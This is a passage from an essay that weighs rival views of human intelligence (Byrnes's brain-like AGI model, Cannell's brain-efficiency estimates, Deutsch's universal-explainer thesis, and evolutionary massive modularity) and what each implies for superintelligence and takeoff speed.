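Byrnes gives evolution a larger role. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which makes up more than 90 percent of its volume, and a steering subsystem, which makes up the rest. The learning subsystem consists mainly of the cortex, the striatum (the largest part of the basal ganglia) and the cerebellum. He thinks it is useless to the animal at first, like a blank flash drive or a neural network with random connection strengths, and becomes useful only by learning.

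The genome still supplies the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and settings such as how fast each part learns, so a brain that learns from scratch isn't a blank slate. Byrnes adds that a cortex with 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 places would still count as learning from scratch. Learning from scratch therefore isn't enough to make the brain a general learning system. Byrnes's case for that also depends on Mountcastle's claim that the cortex is uniform, which he accepts.

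Part of his evidence for the empty start comes from the cerebellum. It contains about 50 billion tiny neurons called granule cells, which seem to combine nearby signals partly at random. If the combinations are random, no inherited circuit could be set up in advance to interpret them, so the cells that receive them have to learn what they mean. Genetically identical fruit flies differ in the wiring of a comparable structure, which supports the idea. The argument is good for regions wired this way but applies less to the rest of the brain.

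The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. In the third part of his series, *Two subsystems* (revised 2026), Byrnes compares it to the lines of code in tax software that attach a particular form for a particular state. It holds many specific rules, such as those that produce goosebumps in the cold or make food rewarding during hunger. It also does its own sensory processing. A mouse's brainstem can detect a dark shape expanding overhead, which is often a diving bird, and make the mouse run. The genome couldn't attach that reaction to the visual cortex, because no one can predict which cortical neurons will respond to such shapes before the mouse has learned to see.

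The steering subsystem trains the learning subsystem by sending it rewards and error signals. In Byrnes's simplified example, a human brainstem might reward high social status, while a squirrel's might reward burying nuts. The two animals could then learn very different skills with similar learning machinery.

The steering subsystem has no representation of a tax audit or other things that evolution could not have anticipated, yet people feel fear or shame about them. To explain this, Byrnes proposes a set of circuits that he calls Thought Assessors. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone explains in the magazine Asterisk that each circuit receives signals from the learning subsystem and learns to predict one reaction of the steering subsystem, such as fleeing, laughing or crying. There may be hundreds or thousands of these circuits.

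When a child first touches an electric fence while standing on wet grass, pain signals reach the brainstem, which pulls the hand away, speeds up the heart and sends out a negative reward, all by inherited rules. The child's cortex has already learned to recognise fences and grass, so neurons for both are active. The Thought Assessor for this alarm reaction failed to predict it, and the error strengthens the Thought Assessor's connections from those neurons and any others that were active.

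A standard rule for learning from errors shows how the child comes to fear the right thing. Count the alarm reaction as 1 and no reaction as 0, and let the prediction be the sum of the active connections. After each event,

change in each active connection = ½ × (actual reaction − predicted reaction)

Both connections start at 0. The shock raises each to 0.5, so fence and grass together predict a full reaction. The child then walks across wet grass with no fence nearby. The prediction from the grass alone is 0.5, nothing happens, and its connection falls to 0.25. Two more harmless walks bring it to about 0.06, while the fence connection stays at 0.5. The rule separates the danger from its surroundings without any inherited knowledge of fences, though the brain is more complicated than this.

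The next time the child sees a fence, the Thought Assessor predicts alarm, and the steering subsystem can raise the heart rate before the child feels any pain. Just thinking about climbing the fence activates some of the same neurons, so the plan feels bad and the child drops it. A parent's warning that another fence is electrified can have the same effect if the child has learned what the words mean. An old reaction becomes attached to a new concept, and the resulting rewards train the child's later behaviour.

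Some evidence fits this picture. Marblestone cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues that found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution put most of its detailed instructions there. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send different training signals to different compartments of a learning centre. These findings are stronger evidence for an elaborate steering subsystem than for a cortex that starts out empty, and Marblestone describes the theory as far from validated in its details. Byrnes says his confidence comes mostly from how well the theory has helped him explain other facts about brains and behaviour, which is hard for anyone else to check.

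### From a learning procedure to superintelligence

The argument for superintelligence is that engineers only need to find the learning procedure, and the machine can then learn the rest. A trained neural network may contain millions of feature detectors that nobody designed, produced by a short learning rule. If the brain is similar, engineers don't need to copy most of its complexity.

Byrnes gives a further reason to think the procedure is fairly simple. Humans invented quantum mechanics, which resembles nothing in the lives of hunter-gatherers. He can see how a procedure based on very general regularities, such as that patterns recur and that things are made of other things, might eventually produce such a theory, but not how a complicated one built for ancestral problems would. He also notes that some people live independently and hold jobs without a cerebellum, so engineers may not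 need to reproduce every part of the brain.

But a short procedure can still be hard to find. The idealised agent AIXI takes only a few lines to describe, yet nobody can build it. The brain's learning procedure may be compact and still have taken evolution hundreds of millions of years of trial and error to tune. Byrnes allows for this difficulty. He expects superintelligent brain-like AI in 5 to 25 years but says it could come earlier or later than that. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he denies that language models are already such systems, because he thinks they couldn't found a company and build it up over years without human help.

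Once someone has the procedure, machines could run it faster, on a larger scale, for longer than a human lifetime, and in many copies. Cannell compares brains with the graphics processing units (GPUs) of 2021, the chips on which most AI runs, in *Brain Efficiency* (2022):

| | Human brain | Electronic hardware, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest switching rate | about 1,000 per second | about 1 billion per second |
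| Signal speed | up to 100 metres per second | about 150 million metres per second |
| Power for similar amounts of computation | about 10 watts | about 300 watts |
| Memory | about a million billion bits | less than a thousandth of that on one GPU |

The first two rows suggest that a machine could think a million times faster than a person, but the last two suggest that this would take a lot of power, because power use rises in proportion to speed. By Cannell's estimate, a circuit as efficient as the brain would need 10 kilowatts to run a thousand times faster and 10 megawatts to run a million times faster. If the faster version were packed into the volume of a brain, it would be hotter than the surface of the sun. Engineers could spread it out to cool it, but its signals would then have further to travel.

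Running many copies of a brain-sized network looks easier. One GPU could do as much computation per second as a brain but couldn't store all the connections. About 1,000 GPUs could store them, and could then run about 1,000 copies of the same network at once. Cannell calculated that anyone who knew what is still unknown about how the brain works could train such a group in about a month for about a million dollars. The time is plausible if the copies can pool their experience, because 1,000 copies running at human speed would accumulate 64 years of experience in 23 days.

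Byrnes guesses that when brain-like AIs arrive, the world will already have enough chips and electricity to run the equivalent of hundreds of millions of them. He argues that a large group could do whatever human societies have done, including inventing language and science from nothing. The case for superintelligence then depends less on AI thinking in a better way than people do. If one machine learns as well as a capable person, very many fast copies that share what they learn would surpass any individual, and probably any human organisation.

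Cannell expects these machines to have human-like minds, because they would use similar learning procedures on similar data. Byrnes disagrees, because he thinks a mind also depends heavily on what it is rewarded for. A programmer could reward a machine for increasing a bank balance, which no human brainstem does, and the machine might learn everything people know while caring about none of the same things.

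### Why learning might rule out a sudden leap

The same premise can also support a more cautious forecast, because if intelligence depends mainly on learned content, a better design still has to be trained. Eliezer Yudkowsky popularized a scenario in which a small team's program improves itself from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or months, using very little computing power. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) calls this "brain in a box in a basement". The scenario is easiest to imagine if intelligence depends mainly on clever design.

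Cannell draws this conclusion and sides with the economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky on the question. Hanson expected superintelligences to get their abilities mainly from "vast mental content and computational resources", and comparatively little from new general designs. A program the size of a genome might rewrite itself in an afternoon, but it couldn't acquire a lifetime of experience that quickly, especially experience that depends on slow experiments.

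A better design may need less experience, which weakens this argument. Cannell estimates that a person takes in about 10 billion words in a lifetime, while GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, trained on about 100 billion and was much less capable. He attributes part of the difference to people having senses that connect words to things and choosing what they read. But if part of it comes from a better learning procedure, finding that procedure could produce a large jump in ability from existing data.

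Games show how uncertain these comparisons are. Cannell says that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself Go, learned from about 4 million positions, or 40,000 games, roughly what a professional plays in ten years. But he calculates this from 100,000 updates of 4,000 positions each, which comes to 400 million positions, or 4 million games. The program therefore needed about a hundred times as many games as the professional, so there was much more room for improvement than he thought.

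Copying weakens the argument further. Each person has to learn to read separately, but what one machine has learned can be copied to another as fast as the hardware can transfer it. The need for training therefore delays the first capable machine much more than later copies.

### Is the brain already efficient?

Cannell has a second argument against a sudden leap, which is that evolution has left little room to improve on the brain's hardware. Conventional computers erase information as they work, and physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit, called the Landauer limit:

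minimum energy = *k* × *T* × ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature the result is about 0.02 electronvolts, a very small amount of energy. Yudkowsky had claimed that the brain uses about a million times more energy than the physical minimum.

Cannell answers that the realistic minimum is far higher. He says that erasing a bit reliably takes about 1 electronvolt, that a synapse does something closer to multiplying than to flipping a switch, and that most of the energy in brains and chips goes into moving signals along wires. After accounting for all three, he estimates that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the limit for its size.

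*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes each of these energy requirements. A machine can in principle recover part of the energy it used to store a bit. Cannell's figures imply that multiplying two 8-bit numbers the way the brain does takes about 6,000 electronvolts, whereas a digital device that erased all 16 bits would need only about 0.32. Moving information has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data without using energy.

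Cannell replied that he meant only conventional computers, the kind people know how to build, and agreed that he should say so more carefully. This weakens his claim considerably, from a law of physics to a forecast about engineering. The forecast may still be good, because computers that recover most of their energy are a long way from practical use.

Even so, the claim does little to rule out a leap in software. A program that rewrites its own code changes its algorithms but not its chips, so the energy efficiency of chips isn't the relevant limit. A reader of *Brain Efficiency* made much the same point, arguing that the decisive step is finding algorithms as capable as the brain's. Cannell concedes that his case for the brain's software, which rests largely on vision, is "softer and less quantitative". People recognise complex scenes in a tenth of a second to a second, which leaves time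 for only a dozen to a hundred steps between brain regions, so the brain can't be wasting many. His case doesn't extend to the abilities that would matter most to a machine trying to improve itself. He leaves out the methods people use to discover theories in physics or to design AI, and he accepts that brains are probably very inefficient at multiplying large numbers.

Limits on efficiency also affect how much energy thinking takes more than how much thinking is possible. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts could run 100,000 agents at Cannell's estimate of 1 kilowatt each. The supply of power and chips does limit the number of agents, but the limit is high. A calculation in the discussion of *USD250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* assumes a much higher 20 kilowatts per agent and finds that even 5 terawatts, more electricity than the world produces, would support only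 250 million agents.

Cannell accepts that machines will greatly exceed people, and he expects fairly smooth progress to transform the world by around 2048. He disputes that one machine will race ahead overnight. His critics answered that AI systems only slightly better than people could design better chips or have more of them built. Cannell replied that factories take time to expand, and that training GPT-4 had already used a noticeable fraction of Nvidia's best chips. His strongest argument against an overnight leap thus rests on how fast people and machines can build factories, and it would hold whether or not the brain is a general learner.

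## The view that no mind can understand what people cannot

Cannell and Byrnes think that people are general learners and expect machines of the same kind to overtake them. David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, makes a stronger claim for human generality in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that people are universal explainers, able to create and understand any explanation that any mind could understand. He concludes that no machine could have an idea that was permanently beyond people in the way that quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee.

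Deutsch defines an explanation as an account of what exists, what it does, and how and why. Good explanations, he says, are hard to vary. In Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter is in the underworld, but a different god with a different grief would explain winter just as well. The theory that the tilt of the Earth's axis causes the seasons can't be varied this way. It implies that Australia has summer while Greece has winter, and if that turned out to be false, changing a detail couldn't save the theory.

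Written out in steps, his argument is roughly this:

1. A human brain can run any program, within limits of speed and memory.
2. Tools can raise those limits as high as any other mind's.
3. Every other mind is a physical system, so some program could do whatever it does.
4. People can create new explanations, and nothing about how they do it limits what they can explain.
5. So people could come to understand anything that another mind understands.
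6. So another mind can be faster or have more memory, but it cannot be superior in kind.

Premises 1 to 3 are about hardware. In *David Deutsch*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Deutsch says that every hardware limit on people is a limit of speed or memory. He adds that if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. Premise 4 is about software and is much harder to establish.

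### What a universal computer lacks

Deutsch thinks a universal explainer must be a universal computer, but that being a universal computer is far from enough, since an ordinary office computer is universal and explains nothing. In an essay published by the Oxford Martin School (2012), he argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a program with every mental ability people have, must be possible because some program could do everything a brain does. But nobody knew how to write that program, and he thought the field had made no progress in sixty years.

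Deutsch thinks AI lacks creativity, meaning the ability to create new explanations. He takes his account of creativity from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people develop theories by guessing, criticising their guesses and discarding the ones that fail, rather than by extracting theories from observations. Deutsch thinks that even learning from a teacher works this way. In another interview, Sana Labs' *David Deutsch*, he argues that a listener has to guess what a speaker means, using the speaker's words and behaviour as clues, because knowledge can't be transferred directly from one person to another. He thinks this is why everyone has a slightly different version of their native language.

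Deutsch therefore disagrees with Cannell and Byrnes, who both think the brain learns largely from rewards and errors. In his essay, he says that expecting a machine to turn experiences, rewards and punishments into ideas is like treating infections by balancing the bodily humours. He also thinks that a program which can never break its programmers' rules is not creative, because a creative mind can reject any idea, including the goals someone gave it. In *Knowledge Creation and AI*, Siskin summarises a talk in which Deutsch said that AI, considered as a computer program, is the opposite of AGI.

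He nevertheless suspects that the missing idea is small. People have this ability and apes don't, he argues, so the instructions for it must lie in the differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. The two differ at roughly 35 million single letters, plus some longer stretches. At two bits a letter, the single letters come to less than 10 megabytes, and most of them probably have nothing to do with thinking. But these differences modify an ape brain that can already see, remember and learn, so they would be enough only for someone who already had such a brain.

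Language models have not changed his mind. He told The Spectator Australia that AI developers are nowhere near AGI and that existing language models are not the way to reach it. On 30 July 2026 he was the speaker at "Limitations of the LLM Paradigm in Artificial Intelligence", a discussion in the Oxford series *Technology, Computation and Superintelligence*.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed testing whether a future model, GPT-8, could work out a theory of quantum gravity and tell the story of how it did so and why it chose the problem. Deutsch responds, in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, that nobody can test for general intelligence the way they test software. He says that people show they are general through their history, and that thinking is mostly choosing motivations rather than turning prompts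 into output.

Choosing a good problem may well be a different skill from solving one. But it's hard to say what a machine would have to do to meet this standard, and the standard has little to do with how much a machine can achieve. AI models have now found proofs that mathematicians had looked for and missed, though people chose the problems. A system that did this in every science would be better than people at solving scientific problems, even if it never chose one itself. If Deutsch is right, the system would lack something people have, but it could still be far better than they are at nearly everything they asked it to do.

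### Chimpanzees and closed questions

The astrophysicist Martin Rees has suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. The science writer John Horgan agrees in Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, arguing that natural selection shaped people to reproduce, not to understand black holes. His argument makes it surprising that people understand a fair amount about black holes. Since they do, selection evidently didn't confine human thought to what helped people reproduce.

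Horgan also says that physicists accept quantum mechanics because it works, not because it makes sense to them. Deutsch thinks it makes perfect sense if there are many universes, and Horgan asks whether an explanation that convinces almost nobody else is really an explanation. The many-worlds view has more support than that. In a survey that *Nature* published in 2025, about 15 percent of the physicists who responded favoured it. Physicists' failure to agree after a century is some evidence that quantum mechanics is hard to understand, but very little evidence that people never will.

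Deutsch replies to Rees that if human brains lack only speed or memory, people can make up the difference with computers, as they already do with pencil and paper. If brains lack something that no amount of speed or memory could supply, he argues, then part of the world is inexplicable to people in principle, and he regards believing this as no better than believing in the supernatural.

That last step doesn't follow, because a fact can have a natural explanation that some minds cannot grasp. Chimpanzees don't understand quantum theory, for example, but that doesn't make it supernatural.

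Deutsch gave Patel a better argument. If aliens had a special piece of brain that let them grasp concepts beyond quantum theory, it would have to work by exchanging signals with the rest of the brain. Engineers could therefore build a device that computed the same signals, attach it to a human brain, and give the person the same concepts. Deutsch thinks someone born unable to feel love could gain the ability this way.

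But this shows only that someone could turn a person into a mind that understands. Deutsch guesses that a sufficiently intricate rewiring of an ape's neurons could likewise give it a human mind. If that is right, an ape's hardware is nearly as good as a person's, yet apes don't understand quantum theory. Rees could accept this and say that people, as they are now, may also be unable to understand some things. Good hardware doesn't rule that out, so Deutsch's conclusion depends on premise 4, his claim about human creativity.

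His main support for that premise is an analogy with other systems that suddenly became universal. Roman numerals need new symbols, or very long strings of old ones, as numbers get larger. A modest change, to ten digits whose values depend on their place, made it possible to write any whole number, and no other notation can write more of them. Deutsch thinks the ability to explain is similar, in that a being either has it or doesn't, and one that has it can improve only in speed and memory.

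One weakness of the analogy is that a system is universal only for some range of things. Ten digits and place value cover the whole numbers, but one half and the square root of two need further conventions. Deutsch needs the range to be everything that has an explanation. Mathematicians can also prove what a number system can express, but nobody has proved what human creativity can reach. Deutsch would not expect a proof, since Popper's view is that people never prove theories about the world. Premise 4 is therefore a conjecture, and much less secure than the mathematics of universal machines.

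Patel questions whether creativity is all or nothing. A cat may work out that pulling down a door handle opens the door, then climb onto a worktop and jump at the handle, without having seen another cat do it. That looks like a small amount of conjecture and testing. If creativity comes in degrees, people might have more of it than cats but still only a limited amount. Deutsch replies that the cat's genes contain a very sophisticated program for dealing with new surroundings, like the one that lets a wolf chase a rabbit through unfamiliar trees. He reserves creativity for things like telling a story around a campfire. He may be right, but it is hard to see what a cat could do to prove him wrong. A more capable being could equally describe human science as the output of a sophisticated inherited program.

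In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn set out the most careful version of the idea that human understanding has a permanent limit. McGinn calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot let it understand that theory. A monkey may be able to understand things that are closed to a rat, and a person may be able to understand things that are closed to a monkey. He argued that an explanation of how brains produce consciousness exists and contains nothing miraculous, but that people are cognitively closed to it.

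McGinn argued that people have two ways of approaching the problem, and each misses half of it. Through introspection they are aware of their experiences but not of the brain processes behind them, and when they look at brains they find cells and chemicals arranged in space but no experiences. People can infer things they cannot see, as physicists infer particles. But he thought that inferences from physical things would only ever lead to more physical things, so no amount of brain science would produce the missing concept.

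Deutsch can answer McGinn with Popper's account of creativity. If people guess their theories rather than derive them from observation, then what they can observe doesn't limit what they can think of. Physicists have concepts of curved space-time, which nobody has seen, and of quantum states, which are unlike anything in human perception. This is a strong reply, but closure remains possible because a brain might never produce certain guesses, and people would have no way to notice which ones they were missing. Another mind could try to explain the missing ideas to them, but they might not be able to follow.

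The fact that a problem has baffled people for a long time is weak evidence that they can never understand it. Sripada (2026) argues in *AI and the Retreat of Mysterianism About the Mind* that scientists believed for decades that the mind was physical machinery while having almost no idea how it could use language open-endedly or reason flexibly, and that language models are changing that. But McGinn's own example is consciousness, which is a different and probably harder problem.

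### Differences between people

If everyone is a universal explainer, it is puzzling that so few people can follow quantum theory. Patel raises this with Deutsch, citing an American literacy survey in which 21 to 24 percent of adults were in the lowest group. He says these people could not find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip, and asks whether they could have invented quantum computing.

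Patel overstates the finding. The 1992 survey reported that many people in the lowest group could total a deposit slip. About a quarter of the group were immigrants who may still have been learning English, and more than 60 percent hadn't finished high school. Those details fit Deutsch's answer that the cause is mostly software. He thinks anyone without brain damage could learn these things if they wanted to enough and had the background knowledge. When his relatives had to emigrate, they quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. Someone from a culture without physics or formal logic would have to learn much more than a language to understand quantum computers, but nothing in their brain would prevent it.

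Patel also cites identical twins who grew up in different families. He says that their IQ scores correlate at about 0.8, roughly the same as the correlation between the same people's scores on two different days, and that genes acting on the brain explain this well. Deutsch replies that some trait nobody has measured might lead parents to treat both twins alike, perhaps around age four, and that this treatment might determine IQ. Patel rightly finds it odd that researchers have never identified a trait that parents in separate families respond to so reliably. Deutsch's explanation is possible, but no evidence supports it.

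Deutsch's theory already allows brains to differ in speed and memory, and genes could easily affect both. Twins might then score alike because they learn at similar rates and can keep similar amounts in mind, while everyone could still understand the same things given long enough. But if fairly small differences in speed and memory decide who will understand quantum theory within a lifetime, a machine with enormously more of both could understand things that no person would live long enough to learn.

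### Explanations too large to hold in mind

People can keep only about four unrelated items in mind at once. Perhaps some explanations have thousands of parts that make sense only together, so that a person could check every part and still not understand the whole.

A proof from 2016 shows what this might be like. Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek asked whether it is possible to colour each whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. Their computer showed that this is possible up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. The proof filled about 200 terabytes. A person reading 25 characters a second would need about 250,000 years to read it.

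Mathematicians understand the question and the method, and they have good reason to trust the result, but nobody can say why the limit falls at 7,825. Deutsch could reply that a proof isn't always an explanation. There may be no reason beyond the enormous list of cases, and then no mind could understand the result any better. If there is a reason, people can look for it.

He would also expect people to deal with a large explanation by inventing concepts that combine many parts into one. Physicists, for example, understand the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. This has worked very well in science, but it may not always work. Where it fails, a person can leave the parts in a computer, but then it is unclear whether the person understands the explanation. Deutsch likes a remark that he attributes to Einstein, "My pencil and I are more clever than I," which could also mean that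 the understanding belongs to the person and the tool together. Similarly, the man in Searle's Chinese room could carry out every step of a superintelligent machine's program without knowing what the machine was thinking about.

Games offer a little evidence that people can sometimes understand a superior player afterwards, as Deutsch would predict. Davidmanheim (2025), in *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, notes that people can watch superhuman chess and mostly see what the program is doing. When the Go program AlphaGo played move 37 of a game in 2016, commentators first took it for a mistake, but players later learned to make sense of it. But chess and Go have short, fixed rules, and Davidmanheim leaves open that a superintelligence might become impossible to understand in other domains. A clear example of a good explanation that people cannot understand would be hard to find, because anyone who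 recognises an explanation as good must already understand a fair part of it.

### How much "only faster" concedes

Suppose a task takes 10¹² simple steps, and that a person does one step per second while a machine does 10⁹.

| | Calculation | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 10¹² steps ÷ 1 per second | about 31,700 years |
| Machine | 10¹² steps ÷ 10⁹ per second | about 17 minutes |

A person carrying out a trillion steps without sleeping would have had to start during the last ice age to finish today. Even if they slipped once in every million steps, they would make a million mistakes. No unaided person could do the task in practice, though it is within human reach in principle.

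Deutsch answers that the person can use the machine, and then the task takes both of them 17 minutes. That works when the machine can do the whole job without stopping. But if the task pauses 1,000 times for a person to study a result and decide what to try next, and each decision takes ten minutes, the decisions alone take about a week without sleep, however fast the computer is. A machine that made the decisions as part of its own 10¹² steps would still finish in 17 minutes, about 600 times faster. People could close that gap only by speeding up their own thinking. Deutsch expects them to be able to, but Patel doubts that anyone can expand a brain's speed and memory so easily, and nobody yet knows how to do it.

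Extra speed sometimes helps surprisingly little. Deutsch mentions the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Someone who checked one route per second could try every route through 12 cities in about eight months. A machine a billion times faster could handle 19 cities in about five weeks, but 20 would take it nearly two years. Mathematicians have done far better with clever methods, and in 2006 a team proved that it had found the shortest route through 85,900 points. So a better idea can help more than a billionfold increase in speed. But a mind that thinks faster can also try out more ideas in a given time, so this limits it much less than it limits a machine that only calculates faster.

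The sociologist Harry Collins argues in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* that genuine discovery requires belonging to a community of scientists. But even he accepts that computers working with clean data or fixed rules can discover things that people cannot, because people lack the speed and endurance.

Deutsch himself accepts most of the premises a worried reader would need. He writes in his essay that one exceptionally creative person can be thousands of times as productive as most people and can do enormous harm, and that anyone could copy an AGI onto many computers at the touch of a button. He doesn't think this makes AGIs a special danger, because good and evil ideas have always competed and he expects them to keep competing on any hardware. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments* credits his work with ending about a decade of conviction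 that AI was humanity's greatest threat. Yet if his argument is sound, it rules out only Bostrom's quality superintelligence, and only if "better in kind" means having ideas that people could never understand. A million fast copies of a capable mind could still invent a weapon or take over an industry in a month, even if people could understand a few years later how they had done it.

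## The view that the mind is a set of evolved specialists

Deutsch, Cannell and Byrnes think that one general ability accounts for most of what people can learn. The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby, who founded an influential school of evolutionary psychology, argued instead that the mind has many separate abilities. *Evolutionary Psychology and Normal Science* (Egeland, 2022) quotes their comparison of the mind to a "confederation of hundreds or thousands of functionally dedicated computers". One might be for judging food, another for choosing mates, and another for detecting predators.

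Psychologists call this view massive modularity because it extends Fodor's idea of modules from perception to the whole mind. It leaves some room for general abilities. In *Adaptive specializations, social exchange, and the evolution of human intelligence*, Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby (2010) accept that people have a few general-purpose reasoning tools but argue that these would be very weak by themselves.

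### Two arguments against a general mechanism

Tooby and Cosmides argued that a purely general mechanism would face a combinatorial explosion, in which the number of options grows too fast for it to consider them all. Suppose a hunter-gatherer hears a rustle in the grass and can take any of ten actions each second. Over ten seconds, there are ten billion (10¹⁰) possible sequences of actions. If the rustle came from a leopard, a mind that had to compare them all would not decide in time to escape. A module for avoiding predators would consider only a few responses, such as freezing, running or climbing a tree.

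They also argue that no single standard of success fits every problem. A creature that learns by trial and error has to recognise its errors, and *The logic of social exchange* (Cosmides, 1989) argues that what counts as an error differs from problem to problem. Success in feeding means getting calories without swallowing poison. Success in mating means, among other things, finding a healthy partner who isn't a close relative. Someone who makes a mistake with a leopard may not survive to learn from it. All three problems matter to evolution because they affect how many descendants a person leaves, but that result comes too late for the person to learn from it.

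Both arguments work well against the idea of a learner with no built-in guidance, but few people defend that idea. Several standards of success require several rewards, but one kind of learning can still serve them all. Byrnes's theory already includes this arrangement, with separate inherited rewards for food, safety and status in the brainstem and a single system that learns from them.

A general learner can also escape the combinatorial explosion by learning which options are worth considering. AlphaZero examines a tiny fraction of the possible moves in Go, and it learned by playing which ones to examine. Egeland gives the immune system as another example. It produces an enormous variety of antibodies and multiplies the cells whose antibodies fit an invader, so one general procedure can defeat a germ that no ancestor encountered. Barrett, Pollet and Stulp conclude in *From computers to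 cultivation* (2014) that neither combinatorial explosion nor the other standard arguments can rule out general mechanisms. Massive modularity therefore needs experimental support.

### The Wason selection task

The best-known experiments use a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1966. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, K, 4 and 7. The rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule.

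The answer is A and 7. An odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. The 4 can't break it, because the rule allows any letter behind an even number. According to *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*, five of the first 128 students to try the puzzle got it right. Forty-six percent chose A and 4, and 33 percent chose A alone.

People do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18, and the cards show a beer drinker, a Coke drinker, a 24-year-old and a 16-year-old. The puzzle has the same logical form, but most people correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. Many psychologists thought familiarity explained the difference. Cosmides thought people were using a module for detecting cheaters, meaning those who take a benefit without meeting the requirement for it. She reasoned that trading favours could never have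 evolved among people who couldn't tell who was cheating them.

To separate the two explanations, she invented rules that nobody could have seen before. One was that any man who eats cassava root must have a tattoo on his face. In one story, cassava was a prized aphrodisiac that the tribe reserved for tattooed men. In another, the same rule only described who ate what, perhaps because tattooed men lived where cassava grew. She gave the puzzles to 24 Harvard students. In a second experiment, with another 24, the social contract was a private bargain instead of a law.

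| Type of rule | Correct, law | Correct, private bargain |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar social contract | 75% | 71% |
| Unfamiliar description | 21% | 25% |
| Abstract, with letters or numbers | 25% | 29% |
| Familiar description, about transport | 46% | 38% |

Familiarity can't explain these results, since an unfamiliar contract was easier than a familiar description. Cosmides then reversed the rule to "If a man has a tattoo on his face, then he eats cassava root." The logically correct choices were now the tattooed man and the man who wasn't eating cassava, neither of whom could be cheating. Only one of the 24 students chose them, while 16 chose the cassava eater and the man without a tattoo, the two possible cheaters. So the story about cassava had not simply made students more logical. But they may have understood the reversed rule as any sensible listener would, to mean that only tattooed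 men may eat cassava.

The psychologists Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak had proposed a broader explanation, that people learn a general scheme for permissions of the form "to do this, you must first do that". Cosmides and colleagues tested it by removing the benefit from the rule. In their story, tribal elders required people to tie a piece of red volcanic rock around the ankle before doing a certain activity. The possible rule-breakers were found by 80 percent of students when the activity was going out at night, 52 percent when it was staying home, and 44 percent when it was taking out the garbage.

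Students' performance also depended on the intentions of the people they were checking. They had to check whether volunteers had followed a rule that only residents of a town could attend its excellent school. Sixty-eight percent chose the right records when the volunteers were mothers handling their own children's applications, compared with 45 percent when the volunteers were angry and wanted to cause chaos, and 27 percent when they were absent-minded old ladies. A general scheme for permissions does not explain this difference, because the same records would show a violation in every case.

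These results are good evidence that cheating has some special effect, but they don't fully rule out the broader scheme. No one could gain by cheating on the rules about staying home and taking out garbage, yet students did better on them than on ordinary descriptions, where Cosmides and colleagues put the usual success rate at 5 to 30 percent. With only 25 students for each rule, the exact figures are also uncertain.

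The strongest objection comes from the anthropologist Dan Sperber and the psychologist Vittorio Girotto, who argue in *Does the selection task detect cheater detection?* (2002) that people barely reason about the puzzle and choose whichever cards seem relevant. In one experiment, the prince of an imaginary country with no social security insists that if a person is of working age, that person has a job. Seventy percent of people correctly checked the working-age person and the person without a job. Nobody in the story is cheating, but "unemployed" is a familiar idea and the prince is plainly denying that anyone fits it. When the prince said instead that people over 65 have no job, only 25 percent chose correctly.

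If people can do this well without any cheaters, success on the cassava puzzle is weak evidence for a cheater-detection module. Cosmides, Tooby and Laurence Fiddick had replied that when a general and a specialised mechanism both apply, the specialised one takes over. If so, the card puzzle can't easily show which one is at work. Brain damage would provide better evidence. Cosmides and colleagues mention that it can impair reasoning about social exchange but spare reasoning about safety precautions, though that finding rests mainly on a single patient.

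Sperber and Girotto's explanation doesn't favour a general learner either, because they think people judge relevance with an evolved module for understanding what speakers mean. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* reports that the subject matter of a logic problem affects language models' answers too. Language models didn't evolve to catch cheaters, so a system can show such effects without an evolved module, although the models may have picked up the pattern from the writing of people who do have one.

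### One learning rule for bees, goldfish and people

The critics' best argument for their own view comes from associative learning. Bolhuis, Brown and colleagues (2011), in *Darwin in Mind*, point out that one formula, the Rescorla–Wagner rule, explains the results of hundreds of experiments, including studies of honeybees looking for food, goldfish avoiding danger and people making inferences. The same rule separated the electric fence from the wet grass in the example of the frightened child.

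If a rat has learned that a light always comes before a shock, it learns very little about a tone that is later added to the light. The rule also explains this result. When the rat sees the light, it already predicts 1, the full value of the shock, so the actual shock minus the predicted one is 1 − 1 = 0. The rule therefore implies that the rat will learn nothing about the tone, even if the light, tone and shock occur together many times. The calculation is the same whether the animal is learning about food, pain or other animals.

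Bolhuis and colleagues call this an unassailable case for domain-general mechanisms. It is very strong evidence that such mechanisms exist, which Cosmides and colleagues accept, but weaker evidence that these mechanisms account for most human thought. Even associative learning has inherited biases. Rats, for instance, readily link a taste with later sickness but are much slower to link a sound with it.

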